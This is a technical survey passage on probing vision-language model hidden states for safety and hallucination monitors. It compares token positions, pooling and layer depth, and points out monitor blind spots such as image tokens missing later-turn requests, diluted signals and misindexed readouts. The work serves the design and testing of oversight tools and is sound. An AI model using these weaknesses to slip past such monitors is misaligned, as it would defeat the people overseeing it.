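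The argument only requires that no image token attends to the request. The result would still hold if a decoder let image tokens attend to each other in both directions, because they would only exchange information about the image and the system prompt. The argument would fail if the mask let image tokens attend forward to the request. Since Zhang and colleagues tested only two models, a developer who uses another one should repeat the swap, which takes two forward passes.

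Image-token probes ignore the request, which can be an advantage when labels depend on the image alone. On VSCBench, a safety benchmark with such labels, the best image-token probe on Qwen3-VL-8B reached an AUROC of 0.927, against 0.853 for the best probe on the final prompt token. On SmolVLM2, the figures were 0.867 and 0.722. One possible reason is that a probe on the final prompt token has to learn to ignore wording differences unrelated to the label.

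### System prompts, chats and several images

A policy in the system prompt may affect the image tokens, so an operator who edits the prompt changes the probe's input and should test the probe again. Even if the policy has this effect, the model may not compare the image with the policy at these positions.

In a chat, the timing of an image upload affects what a probe on the image tokens can detect. If a user uploads a photograph of a medicine cabinet in the first turn and asks a dangerous question about it in the fifth, the image tokens keep their first-turn states, so a probe on them cannot detect the question. If the user describes the dangerous plan before uploading the photograph, the image tokens can attend to that description. A probe trained only on single requests with the image first has had no training examples of such states, so its threshold may not hold.

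When a prompt contains several images, the tokens of the second image can reflect the first image and any text in between, but the first image's tokens can't reflect the second. If a label depends on comparing two images, such as whether they show the same person, a probe has to read the tokens of the later image or of the text that follows it.

An operator who controls the prompt template could put the request before the image so that the image tokens can carry information about both. This changes the input to the whole model, and answers may get worse if the model was trained mostly on the other order. The test by Zhang and colleagues shows that the image tokens' states react to a request placed before the image, but not that they separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

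The limit also means that, under a fixed system prompt, a probe needs to score an image at the start of the conversation only once, however many questions the user asks about it.

### What changes from layer to layer

Like the projector, the decoder layers cannot add information about the picture to the image tokens, but they can make a label easier or harder for a linear probe to read.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on the average of the image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, also known as LLaVA-1.6, to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Probes throughout the decoder performed about as well as linear classifiers on encoders trained without labels, such as DINO. The main object in a photograph therefore remains readable from a plain average deep into the decoder, although ImageNet is a favorable case because the object usually fills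 much of the picture.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, looked at single patches instead of an average. They drew diagrams of five labeled nodes connected by arrows and trained probes for 11 properties:

- the color and shape of node A, and how many arrows enter and leave it;
- the color and line style of the arrow between nodes A and B, whether it exists and which way it points;
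- whether a two-step path leads from A to B;
- how many nodes have the label A, and how many arrows there are.

Each probe predicted one property from one layer and was trained on all patch positions together. The test diagrams shared a fixed layout, so accuracy could be measured separately at each position.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, probe accuracy at the best patch was nearly the same at the decoder's input as at the end of the encoder, and it changed little in later decoder layers. Probes could read node properties and counts. Accuracy on arrow properties mostly stayed near chance in these diagrams but was above chance in a second set made from flowcharts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B had broadly similar curves.

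Small gains over chance mean little on this measure, because it is the highest test accuracy among many positions. With 200 test images and two classes, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so the best of several hundred positions can easily score well above chance by luck.

These probes also didn't need information about the user's question, because they always predicted the property of the same node or arrow. In probes of the question's own tokens, accuracy rose sharply at the words that name the node. This fits the causal mask, since the decoder can't select the requested node until it has processed those words.

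Information can stay readable in image tokens after the decoder has stopped using it. Yoshida and colleagues took every patch where probe accuracy was above chance and replaced its state with an average state. They then did the same to an equal number of random patches. The table shows how many more points of answer accuracy Qwen3-VL-8B lost with the probe-selected patches than with the random ones.

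| Property | Decoder layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of node A | 52.0 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| Arrows entering node A | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Color of the arrow between A and B | 28.8 | 30.7 | 0.0 |

The answer still depended on the arrow's color halfway up the decoder, but by layer 35 it depended on none of these patches. Rajaram and colleagues found an earlier cutoff in LLaVA-NeXT, where setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. However, their coherence score mostly reflects whether the text is well formed, so a fluent description of the wrong picture could also score well. The diagram experiment measured correct answers, so it is the better guide to when a decoder stops needing its image tokens, at least for Qwen3-VL.

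### Where in the image the information sits

The diagram study also mapped accuracy by patch. In Qwen3-VL, the patches that revealed the color or shape of node A lay around that node, and their location shifted with it when the researchers moved it to the other side of the picture. Counts were readable from almost every patch, including those in the empty white background. The maps hardly changed between decoder layers.

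In LLaVA-1.5, by contrast, background patches predicted even node A's properties better than the patches showing node A. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the model uses these positions for storage, since a blank background has little information of its own. Developers who want to pool over an object's outline should first map accuracy by position for their own model, because the signal may be elsewhere.

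Their first probes also relied on a shortcut. A probe for the color of node A reached 100% on some patches by outputting whatever color was there, whether or not the patch belonged to node A. The researchers fixed this by adding an equal number of diagrams that lacked the node or arrow in question, labeled "absent". A token-level probe for one company's logo would similarly need training images that contain other logos.

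### How pooling dilutes a small signal

Suppose a linear probe scores each of 1,000 image tokens. In harmless images, the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a violating image, 10 of the tokens score 3 higher on average, perhaps because they show a small weapon. Assume for now that the noise is independent across tokens.

The mean over all tokens rises by 10 × 3 / 1,000 = 0.03. Its standard deviation is 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so the two classes are about 0.95 standard deviations apart. If the probe averages only 100 tokens and these include all 10, the mean rises by 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.1, which puts the classes 3 standard deviations apart. In general, if m of the n tokens in the average carry a shift of δ standard deviations, the separation is

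d = mδ / √n

Irrelevant tokens increase n but not m. The next table compares several ways to read the same image, assuming normally distributed scores. For the regional rows, all 10 tokens lie in the same region, which is one of ten regions of 100 tokens each.

| What the monitor uses | Separation d | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last image token, if it carries no signal | 0 | 0.50 | 5% |
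| Mean over all 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.75 | 24% |
| Highest of the ten regional means | – | 0.92 | 68% |
| Highest single-token score | – | 0.98 | 88% |
| Mean over the right 100 tokens | 3.0 | 0.98 | 91% |
| Mean over the right 10 tokens | 9.5 | 1.00 | over 99% |

The **last image token**, which Kogilathota and colleagues read in their hallucination study, can attend to the whole image and could in principle summarize it. But the causal mask doesn't force the decoder to collect information there, and the stable maps in the diagram study don't suggest that it does. This token is a reasonable choice for something like a count, which was readable nearly everywhere, but a risky one for a small object in a corner.

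The **mean over all tokens** works best for signals that cover much of the image. If 100 tokens each carried a shift of 1 instead, the overall mean would catch 94% of violations at the same false-alarm rate, while the highest single-token score would catch only 22%.

A monitor that uses **regional means** has to find the right region. It can score each region with the same probe and take the highest score, or join the regional vectors into one long input, as in the driving-scene study. With ten regions in LLaVA-1.5, joining the vectors takes 40,960 weights instead of 4,096. The training images also have to include violations in every region, because each region gets its own weights.

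The **highest single-token score** can be used without knowing the location in advance, but one odd token can trigger an alarm. The threshold also depends on the number of tokens. In this example, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms with 1,000 tokens gives 19% with 4,000, so a model that uses more tokens for larger images needs a separate threshold for each image size.

Real image tokens are not independent. Lighting, image style or an edited system prompt can shift all the scores in an image together, and averaging doesn't remove such a shift. If any two tokens in an image have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a mean over n tokens is

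ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With ρ = 0.1, the separation falls from 0.95 to 0.09 for the overall mean, and from 3 to 0.91 for the mean over the 100 relevant tokens. Subtracting the mean of the other 900 tokens from their mean cancels the shared part and brings the separation back to 3. But the monitor then misses anything that raises the scores evenly across the image.

### Selecting the tokens that matter

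If a violation affects only a few tokens, selecting just those tokens gives the best result in the table. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that safety-relevant information is often in a small subset of image tokens. Their defense changes the model's activations, but its selection step could also choose tokens for a probe.

They take the decoder's input vectors for nine words, such as "violence", "fraud" and "weapons", and compute the cosine similarity between each image token and each word vector. They select the tokens whose similarity exceeds a threshold and add the matching word vectors to them. On Qwen2-VL-7B, changing 0.5% to 1% of the image tokens was enough for an effective defense. Changing more, up to half, brought little extra safety and made the model worse at ordinary image tasks.

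This is only indirect evidence that the risk signal is localized. The experiment shows that adding a signal to a few tokens can make the model refuse, but this could happen even if the original signal were spread over the whole image. A more direct test would be to probe the selected tokens and an equal number of random ones on the same images.

Word vectors also may not find the right tokens. Rajaram and colleagues tried to change how LLaVA-NeXT described an image by adding directions derived from text to its image tokens, and these worked no better than random directions. Directions computed from the image tokens themselves did change the descriptions. Yet Wang and colleagues report that their word vectors cut the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.6-7B from 49.4% to 3.6%. Both results can be right, because making a model refuse is a different task from making it describe a different object.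 For a probe, it is safer to learn the direction from labeled image tokens and to use word vectors only where there are no labeled images yet.

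## The final prompt token and the first generated tokens

When the image comes before the request, a probe that evaluates the two together usually reads the final prompt token. This position can attend to the whole prompt, and its hidden states are available before the model generates any text.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the request affects the state at this position. They paired each of their photographs with one harmless and one harmful request, and measured the relative distance between the two resulting states in Qwen3-VL-8B. At the final prompt token, the distance grew from 0.06 at layer 4 to 0.75 at layer 35. Probes there had an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.96, depending on the layer, compared with 0.5 at the image tokens. But the wording alone is enough to tell these requests apart, so the result doesn't show that the state combines the wording with the image.

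The decoder also computes the first token of its answer from this position:

z = W·h(M+N, L)

Each row of the matrix W belongs to one entry in the vocabulary, and z contains one score per entry, called a logit. The same vector has some information about words that come much later. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) had InstructBLIP, an older VLM, describe pictures, then compared this vector with the vectors of the objects in the description. Objects that were in the picture had a higher average similarity to it than invented ones. This difference in averages doesn't mean that a probe could flag a particular word in advance.

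The request can worsen probe performance when the image alone determines the label, as on VSCBench. When Zhang and colleagues replaced every request in that benchmark with neutral filler and retrained the probes on the final prompt token, the best AUROC on Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0.850 to 0.907.

### The token that a chat template puts last

The model receives the user's question inside a chat template, which is fixed text that marks who is speaking. After the question, the template usually adds a marker that closes the user's turn and another that opens the model's turn, so the final prompt token is part of the template. In Qwen's models it is normally the line break after the word "assistant", and in LLaVA-1.5 it is the colon after that word.

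The final prompt token is the same in every request, so its vector at the decoder's input is constant and a probe there has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any signal at this token in later layers must have arrived through attention. The last token of the user's own text varies between requests, so a probe on it can learn from the token itself. For example, if most violations in the training set are instructions and most harmless requests are questions, the probe can learn to detect question marks.

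With a chat template, the states at the last word of the request and at every closing marker after it depend on both the image and the request, although Zhang and colleagues describe the final prompt token as the earliest state that does. The final position is still the natural default, because training pushes the decoder to gather the information it needs for the first answer token there. Testing the other markers takes little extra compute, since the same prefill produces their states.

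Whichever position a developer picks, the monitor has to read the same one in deployment. There are several easy ways to get this wrong:

- The extraction code leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, while the production server adds it.
- A setting that turns step-by-step reasoning on or off adds its own markers at the end.
- The software pads short prompts in a batch at the end, so the last position contains padding.
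- The code counts positions before the image placeholder expands into hundreds of image tokens, and ends up reading an image token.

A probe that reads the wrong marker may still rank requests well, but its threshold will be wrong. Suppose the scores of harmless requests are normally distributed, and the wrong marker raises every score by one standard deviation. A threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate then flags 26% of harmless requests. If the wrong marker instead lowers every score by the same amount, the false alarm rate drops to 0.4%, but the monitor misses many more violations.

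Misleading names in saved data can hide such errors. Zhang and colleagues found that a column named "request" in an earlier version of their data actually contained the final prompt token. They had expected chance performance on pairs with identical requests and different images, but the column gave 0.83 to 0.96, because the final prompt token attends to the image. A log should therefore record the token's position and text, as well as the layer, including whether "layer 0" means the decoder's input.

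### Predicting hallucinations before the first word

Kogilathota and colleagues tested how well a probe can predict, before a VLM answers, whether the answer will contain a hallucination. They collected 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks: AMBER (3,926), HaloQuest (2,784), POPE (1,230), MME (885), HallusionBench (617) and MathVista (558). About two thirds of the questions have a yes-or-no answer.

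Eight VLMs answered every question, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference. GPT-4 marked an answer as a hallucination if the answer included an invented object, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. The label is therefore close to "wrong answer" and includes failed calculations. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200 answers. Roughly one answer in ten counted as a hallucination.

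The researchers trained a separate probe for each model, site and depth on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The probes are the small networks described earlier, and the one for the encoder reads the average patch vector. The table shows the AUROC, with the last image token read at the last decoder layer.

| Model | Encoder | Last image token | Final prompt token: first depth | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | last layer |
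|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
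| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

In seven of the eight models, the final prompt token at the last layer reaches about 0.90 or more, while neither of the other sites exceeds 0.79 at any depth. (The identity of one model is uncertain. The tables call it LLaVA-Next-8B, but the list of models calls it LLaVA-1.5-8B and links to LLaVA-1.5-7B.)

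At the final prompt token, AUROC improves mostly in the first half of the decoder. Gemma-3 rises from 0.72 to 0.92 by the halfway point and gains only 0.01 after that. Molmo peaks at 0.94 at the halfway point and then declines slightly. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest that later layers specialize in predicting the next token, which may compress other signals. But the test set has only about 200 hallucinated answers per model, so an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of about 0.01. Differences of one or two hundredths between the last three depths are therefore weak evidence for choosing one over another.

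At the last image token, layer depth makes little difference in most models. Gemma-3 falls from 0.67 a quarter of the way through the layers to 0.60 at the end, and Phi-4-VL stays between 0.77 and 0.79.

FastVLM-7B is the exception. Probes on its final prompt token never score above 0.67, and the best score, 0.71, comes from the last image token halfway up the decoder. Kogilathota and colleagues propose that this model integrates image and text more weakly than the others. An indexing error could also explain these scores, because those at the supposed final prompt token look much like those at an image token. Changing the question while keeping the image would show whether the code read the right position.

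The appendix shows what these AUROCs mean for a monitor that refuses risky questions. The researchers chose the threshold that best balanced recall (the share of hallucinations caught) and precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations). For Gemma-3, recall was 71% and precision was 57%. Out of 1,000 questions, about 108 would lead to a hallucination. The monitor would catch 77 of these and miss 31, and it would also refuse 57 questions that the model would have answered correctly. Across the seven models other than FastVLM, recall ranged from 57% to 80% and precision from 49% to 57%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked each threshold on the same questions they used to test it.

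The results also vary by domain:

| Domain | Questions | Hallucination rate | AUROC, final prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal order and video | 170 | 46.9% | 0.456 |
| Knowledge and identity | 646 | 21.2% | 0.694 |
| Math and calculation | 628 | 16.8% | 0.819 |
| Visual understanding | 2,984 | 10.3% | 0.859 |
| Attribute recognition | 3,014 | 7.1% | 0.863 |
| Reading text in images | 514 | 6.9% | 0.855 |

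Spatial reasoning and general questions, the other two domains, have AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.80. The probes do worst on temporal questions, where the models hallucinate most. But a fifth of 170 questions is only 34, so a single model's AUROC on them has a standard error of about 0.10. The result gives no reason to rely on the probe for temporal questions, but it doesn't show that the probe ranks them backwards.

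The AUROC is 0.878 for object errors, 0.827 for a mixed group, 0.804 for attribute errors and 0.708 for relationship errors. One table in the paper lists 3,493 object questions and 1,622 attribute questions, while another has these counts reversed, so the object and attribute labels may be swapped in these results.

### How much the question alone gives away

The paper's text gives an average AUROC of 0.8898 for the final prompt token, but its main table gives 0.8733, which is the correct average of the last-layer scores. The figure in the text is close to 0.8895, the average at three quarters of the depth. With either figure, the final prompt token scores well above the other two sites.

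This lead may arise because, in most of these models, only the final prompt token has access to the question. Some questions are harder than others whatever the picture shows, so a probe could predict many hallucinations from the wording without comparing the question with the image. A text-only control, in which the probe receives the question without the image, would measure this, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports one.

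One score in the table comes close to such a control. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's decoder receives the image through cross-attention layers, the first of which comes after several self-attention layers, so the final prompt token at the shallowest depth should contain nothing about the image. The probe there scores 0.86, compared with 0.77 for the encoder and 0.93 for the best depth. If the extraction worked as described, most of the final prompt token's advantage over the encoder in this model is available from the text alone.

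Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4-VL also score 0.86 at the shallowest depth, while LLaVA and SmolVLM2 are at chance. A constant template marker at the decoder's input would explain the chance results. In the other models, the code may have read a token that varies with the question, or a layer where attention had already added information about the question's wording. Kogilathota and colleagues don't specify which template token they read, and they call the shallowest depth layer 1 in the text and layer 0 in the tables. The scores at that depth may therefore come from different token positions or layers in different models.

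The domain results suggest a similar problem. Based on the published rates and question counts, a score that identified only the domain would reach an AUROC of about 0.64. All eight domain-level AUROCs are below the overall average of 0.873, as expected if part of the overall ranking came from separating easy domains from hard ones. The probes do more than identify the domain, since they reach 0.86 within attribute recognition. But wording can also predict errors within a domain, for example if a model tends to answer yes whenever a question mentions a common object.

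The split between training and test questions could inflate the scores too. Kogilathota and colleagues balanced the split by hallucination type, but they don't report keeping all questions about an image in the same set. POPE, for instance, has six questions about each image. If these fall in both sets, a probe can learn in training that an image causes mistakes and use this on a test question about the same image.

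The study is good evidence that hallucinations can be predicted from the final prompt token, at least on questions like these, but much weaker evidence that the model compares the question with the image at that token. Developers whose users ask different kinds of questions will probably get lower scores.

### The logits of the first token

The model computes the logits for the first generated token at the final prompt token. The generated token then gets its own position and hidden states. "The first token" can therefore refer to either of two adjacent readout positions, and only the second encodes which token the model picked.

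An early study of VLMs used the logits. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained linear probes on them in seven models, including LLaVA-1.5. This is almost the same as probing the last layer at the final prompt token, because z = W·h turns a linear probe on the logits into a linear probe on the hidden state:

v·z + b = (Wᵀv)·h + b

They tested three tasks. The first was detecting questions that a photograph cannot answer, using photographs and questions from blind people. The second was detecting jailbreaks, which here combine a harmful instruction with a matching image. The third was detecting deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. For comparison, they trained probes on CLIP's image and text vectors. The table shows the AUROC.

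| Task | CLIP, image only | CLIP, text only | CLIP, both | LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Deceptive questions | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The LLaVA probe does best on all three tasks, but a text-only probe comes close on jailbreaks and does surprisingly well on deceptive questions. Nobody can tell that a question about three cats is deceptive without seeing the picture, so the text-only probe must be using some other difference between the two sets of questions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the datasets. The jailbreak prompts, for example, often contain phrases such as "without leaving a trace".

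Only the first task clearly benefits from both inputs, and a probe on CLIP's two vectors scores within 0.04 of LLaVA on that task. The high scores on the other two tasks therefore provide little evidence about what the decoder adds.

The probes also need enough training data. On the hardest version of POPE, LLaVA's own answers were right 83.7% of the time. A probe on the first-token logits reached 85.3% with 1,000 training images, but only 82.8% with 100.

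Developers without access to hidden states could use logits or log-probabilities instead, if these are available for the whole vocabulary. Log-probabilities worked about as well as logits, but plain probabilities did much worse. In LLaVA, the middle layers worked at least as well as the logits.

Probes became gradually less accurate on the logits of the second, third and later tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model loses information as it commits to its answer. But the causal mask lets every later position attend to the whole prompt, so the information may remain available in earlier positions and layers while the logits at each new position mostly reflect which word comes next. This simpler explanation fits their result for the end-of-sequence token, where probe accuracy rose again to nearly its level at the first token. The experiment also shows that averaging or joining the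 logits of several tokens can add noise, so using more positions does not always help.

### Reading an answer word by word

A probe on the generated tokens can show which part of an answer is wrong, which a single score for the whole request can't do. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) built such a probe for image descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. For every token in a description, they recorded the last-layer state twice, once with the image in the prompt and once without it. The text was the same both times, so the difference between the two states measures the effect of the image on that token.

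The dataset had 2,000 descriptions and no human labels. A language model listed the objects in each description, and three object detectors checked whether they were in the picture. If an object was missing, every token in its sentence counted as inaccurate, except for phrases about objects that the detectors did find. The next table shows how well a small neural network classifier detected inaccurate tokens, which made up 27% of the data.

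| Input to the classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| State without the image | 67% | 61% |
| State with the image | 69% | 64% |
| Difference between the two | 77% | 67% |

The state without the image can't contain any evidence about the picture, yet it does almost as well as the state with the image. Sun and colleagues think the classifier learned where in a description mistakes usually occur. In a separate set of 16,000 human-labeled descriptions from InstructBLIP, inaccurate statements were more common toward the end. A probe on generated tokens therefore needs a position-only baseline, just as a probe on the prompt needs a text-only one.

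Subtracting the two states gives a clear improvement, but the monitor has to run the decoder a second time on the same text without the image. The difference can also be small for a true statement that the language model would have predicted without the image, such as that the grass is green. Because the labels cover whole sentences or phrases, the experiment doesn't show how precisely the classifier can locate a wrong word.

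Sun and colleagues used the classifier to remove sentences with too few accurate tokens. With a mild threshold, the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 47.2% to 34.0%. The share of real objects that the descriptions covered also fell, from 79.5% to 73.8%. The strictest threshold reduced the two figures to 16.2% and 61.1%.

A more recent system reads an answer after it is finished. Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, describes an entry to a competition in which systems had to mark the hallucinated characters in answers by unnamed VLMs. He gave each finished answer, together with its image and prompt, to a separate Qwen3.5-VL model with 4 billion parameters. A small classifier then read two hidden states for each token:

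z_t = [h_t, h_{t−1}]

Here h_t is the state at the current token and h_{t−1} is the state at the token before it. The reviewing model would predict the current token from h_{t−1}, so the pair can reflect both the model's prediction and what the answer actually contains.

Schwartz varied the layer of h_t while keeping h_{t−1} at a fixed layer. The score is the rank correlation between predicted probabilities and human annotations, averaged over four languages.

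| Layer of the current token | 0 | 6 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.333 | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.372 | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.371 |

The correlation rises until about the middle of the decoder and then stays nearly flat. The sweep probably understates the effect of depth, because the classifier could still use the other state when h_t came from a poor layer. Reading both tokens at layer 16 raised the correlation by another 0.017. But Schwartz ran each configuration only once, and this gain disappeared after he fine-tuned the model with additional data and text extracted from the images.

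The benefit of the second token is also small. In English, replacing the previous token's state with a copy of the current one lowered the correlation by at most 0.008. Shuffling the previous states among positions lowered it by 0.049, but this gives the classifier misleading input, so it doesn't measure how much the correct state adds. A developer could start with one token and add the second only if it helps on their own data.

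The fine-tuned version had an average correlation of 0.454 on the final test, compared with 0.355 for a model about a hundred times larger that looked for hallucinations without special training. The larger model did better in English, though. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so this result is better evidence about training a dedicated reviewer than about probing a frozen model.

### More evidence, but a later warning

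A probe on the final prompt token can stop a request before the user sees any output. Probing generated tokens provides more evidence, but the operator must either delay the text or retract words already on the screen. Schwartz's reviewer can run only after the whole answer has been generated.

Before generation, moreover, there may be no single answer to judge. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) deals with text-only models, but its definition of the target also applies to VLMs. If p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, the hallucination risk is

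p*(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · 1[a is incorrect]

The last factor is 1 for an incorrect answer and 0 for a correct one. Suppose the traffic light is red and the model answers "Red" 70% of the time and "Green" 30% of the time. The risk is 0.3. A probe on the prompt can't determine which answer the user will get, but a probe can distinguish the two cases after the first token is generated.

Random sampling limits how well a probe on the prompt can score. If half of all prompts have a risk of 0.1 and the other half 0.5, a probe that outputs each prompt's exact risk has an AUROC of 0.74. The limit disappears if the model always generates its most probable token, because the prompt then determines the answer. Training labels should therefore come from answers generated with the same sampling settings as in deployment.

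Long answers make early prediction harder. For the yes-or-no questions in the study by Kogilathota and colleagues, the first token is nearly the whole answer, and the decoder computes it from the same state that the probe reads. A long description can go wrong in its fifth sentence, after many tokens that the model has not yet generated when the probe reads the final prompt token. The high AUROCs on yes-or-no questions may therefore not hold for long descriptions.

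This trade-off arises only for labels that depend on the answer. Whether a request violates a policy is settled by the end of the prompt, so the answer adds no new facts about the image or the request. For labels like this, the final prompt token is the best place to start, and generated tokens are mainly useful for checking whether the model complied.

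## How accuracy changes with decoder depth

A probe on the final prompt token can range from chance to nearly perfect accuracy depending on the layer it reads. In the hallucination study by Kogilathota and colleagues, most of the improvement came in the first half of the decoder. Other researchers have tested more layers on other tasks and found that accuracy often rises in a similar way but peaks at different depths.

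### What a layer sweep measures

In a layer sweep, a researcher picks one token position, trains a separate probe on the hidden state after each layer, and plots test accuracy against layer number. Each point measures how well that layer's own probe separates the labels. The probes can have completely different weights, so a probe trained on layer 20 may fail on layer 21 even if the curve shows the same accuracy at both layers.

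A typical decoder layer changes the state at a position in two steps, each of which adds something to the existing vector (normalization omitted):

y = x + attention(x and the earlier positions)

z = y + feed-forward(y)

The final prompt token starts out the same in every request, so information about the image or the request can reach its position only through attention. The feed-forward step can't add information, but it can make what is already there readable by a linear probe. Accuracy can therefore rise with depth either because information reaches the position or because information already there becomes easier for the probe to read, and a sweep over layers alone can't distinguish the two.

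Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical inputs to trace at which layers information reaches the final prompt token. In one pair, the photograph shows a railing at the edge of a drop, and the user asks about standing either "behind" or "beyond" it. Three VLMs with 8 to 32 billion parameters classified each combination of image and text as safe or unsafe. The researchers then copied a hidden state from one run into the other and measured how much the verdict changed. Copying the states at the changed word or the changed part of the image affected the verdict in earlier layers, while copying the state at the final prompt token affected it only in later ones. This pattern appeared in all three models, although the analysis covers only pairs that a model had classified correctly.

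Image tokens don't depend on this transfer, since the vision encoder has already processed the picture. This may be why Yoshida and colleagues found nearly flat accuracy curves at these tokens.

### Why accuracy sometimes falls near the end

A common hypothesis is that the last layers prepare the state for predicting the next token, which makes other information harder to read. The last layer's state at this position is used only to compute the scores W·h, so there is no obvious reason for a policy label or an object count to remain easy to read once the next word is determined.

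A probe's accuracy can fall in later layers even if the information is still there. Suppose a probe's average scores for two classes are 2 standard deviations apart in a middle layer, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and later layers add variation related to word choice. If this variation is independent of the earlier noise and has 1.5 times its standard deviation along the probe's direction, the AUROC falls to 0.78, even though the difference between the class averages hasn't changed. A retrained probe can recover some of the loss by using directions with less of the new variation.

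The hypothesis also implies that the shape of the accuracy curve depends on the label. Accuracy at predicting the true answer may fall when the model settles on a wrong one, while accuracy at predicting the model's own answer should stay high until the end, because the last state produces that answer. The safety verdicts fit this, since a linear readout of the final prompt token predicted the models' verdicts better than it predicted the dataset's labels. Plotting both curves for the same questions would show whether they separate in the late layers.

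Labels that depend on both the image and the request may also be easier to read before the final layer. Zhang and colleagues got their best results on such labels from intermediate layers.

### Document questions at every layer

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, ran full sweeps on three larger models: Qwen2.5-VL 32B, Gemma 3 27B and LLaVA-NeXT 13B. They used four yes-or-no tasks related to reading documents:

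- visual attributes, such as the color or shape of something in a simple picture;
- word recognition, where the question gives either the correct word or a misreading of it;
- document structure, where the model has to say whether a red box contains a title, text, list, figure or table;
- figure understanding, where the question compares elements of a chart.

Each task has 75,000 to 100,000 training examples and 6,000 to 10,000 test examples, with equal numbers of yes and no answers. The image always comes before the question. The researchers trained four linear probes at every decoder layer, each on a different input: the average of the image tokens, the average of the question tokens, the average of the whole sequence, and the last token.

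The image-token probes stayed close to chance (50%) for most models and tasks. Kawasaki and colleagues give two possible reasons, the input order and dilution from averaging. The order alone is enough to explain the result, since image tokens can't reflect a question that comes after them. The near-chance scores also suggest that the pictures alone reveal little about the labels, which is reassuring about the data.

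Probes on the question's tokens often did best in the early layers but got worse near the end. Probes on the last token had low accuracy in the early layers but improved greatly later, reaching the highest accuracy of the four on many tasks and models. Averaging over the whole sequence worked well in some cases and badly in others, probably because it mixes tokens with very different content.

Probes on the question tokens may succeed in early layers without using the image. In the word task, the wrong options are misreadings by a smaller model, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". Many of these aren't real words, so a probe might learn to answer no whenever the word in the question looks misspelled. Training a probe on the questions alone would show how much accuracy this shortcut can provide.

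At the last token, accuracy increased with depth in sharp steps. Within each model, the steps came at about the same layers in all four tasks. In Qwen2.5-VL 32B, which has 64 layers, they came near layers 12–13 and 43–44. The steps were generally larger for visual attributes and word recognition than for document structure and charts. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that the steps mark changes in the type of processing, from general vision to question-related vision and then to language. But all four tasks require a yes-or-no answer in the same format, so the steps might occur at the same layers because the model is preparing that kind of answer. A developer can't assume that a probe for policy violations would improve at those layers too.

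Accuracy often peaked before the last layer. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction might explain this, and that further reasoning steps may also dilute the answer signal after it appears.

### The gap to the model's own answers

The best probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in every combination of model and task. The table gives the accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL 32B in percent. The last two columns show results after the researchers trained all the decoder's layers on the same task for ten epochs.

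| Task | Best probe | Model's answer | Best probe after training | Model's answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual attributes | 92.8 | 68.0 | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| Word recognition | 79.8 | 54.4 | 84.4 | 68.1 |
| Document structure | 92.9 | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 |
| Figure understanding | 70.5 | 63.3 | 72.2 | 66.5 |

Before training, the probe has the same advantage of labeled examples as in the driving-scene study. With training for both, the gap shrinks from 24.8 points to 4.3 on visual attributes but is still 16.3 points on word recognition. So part of the original gap comes from unfamiliarity with the task.

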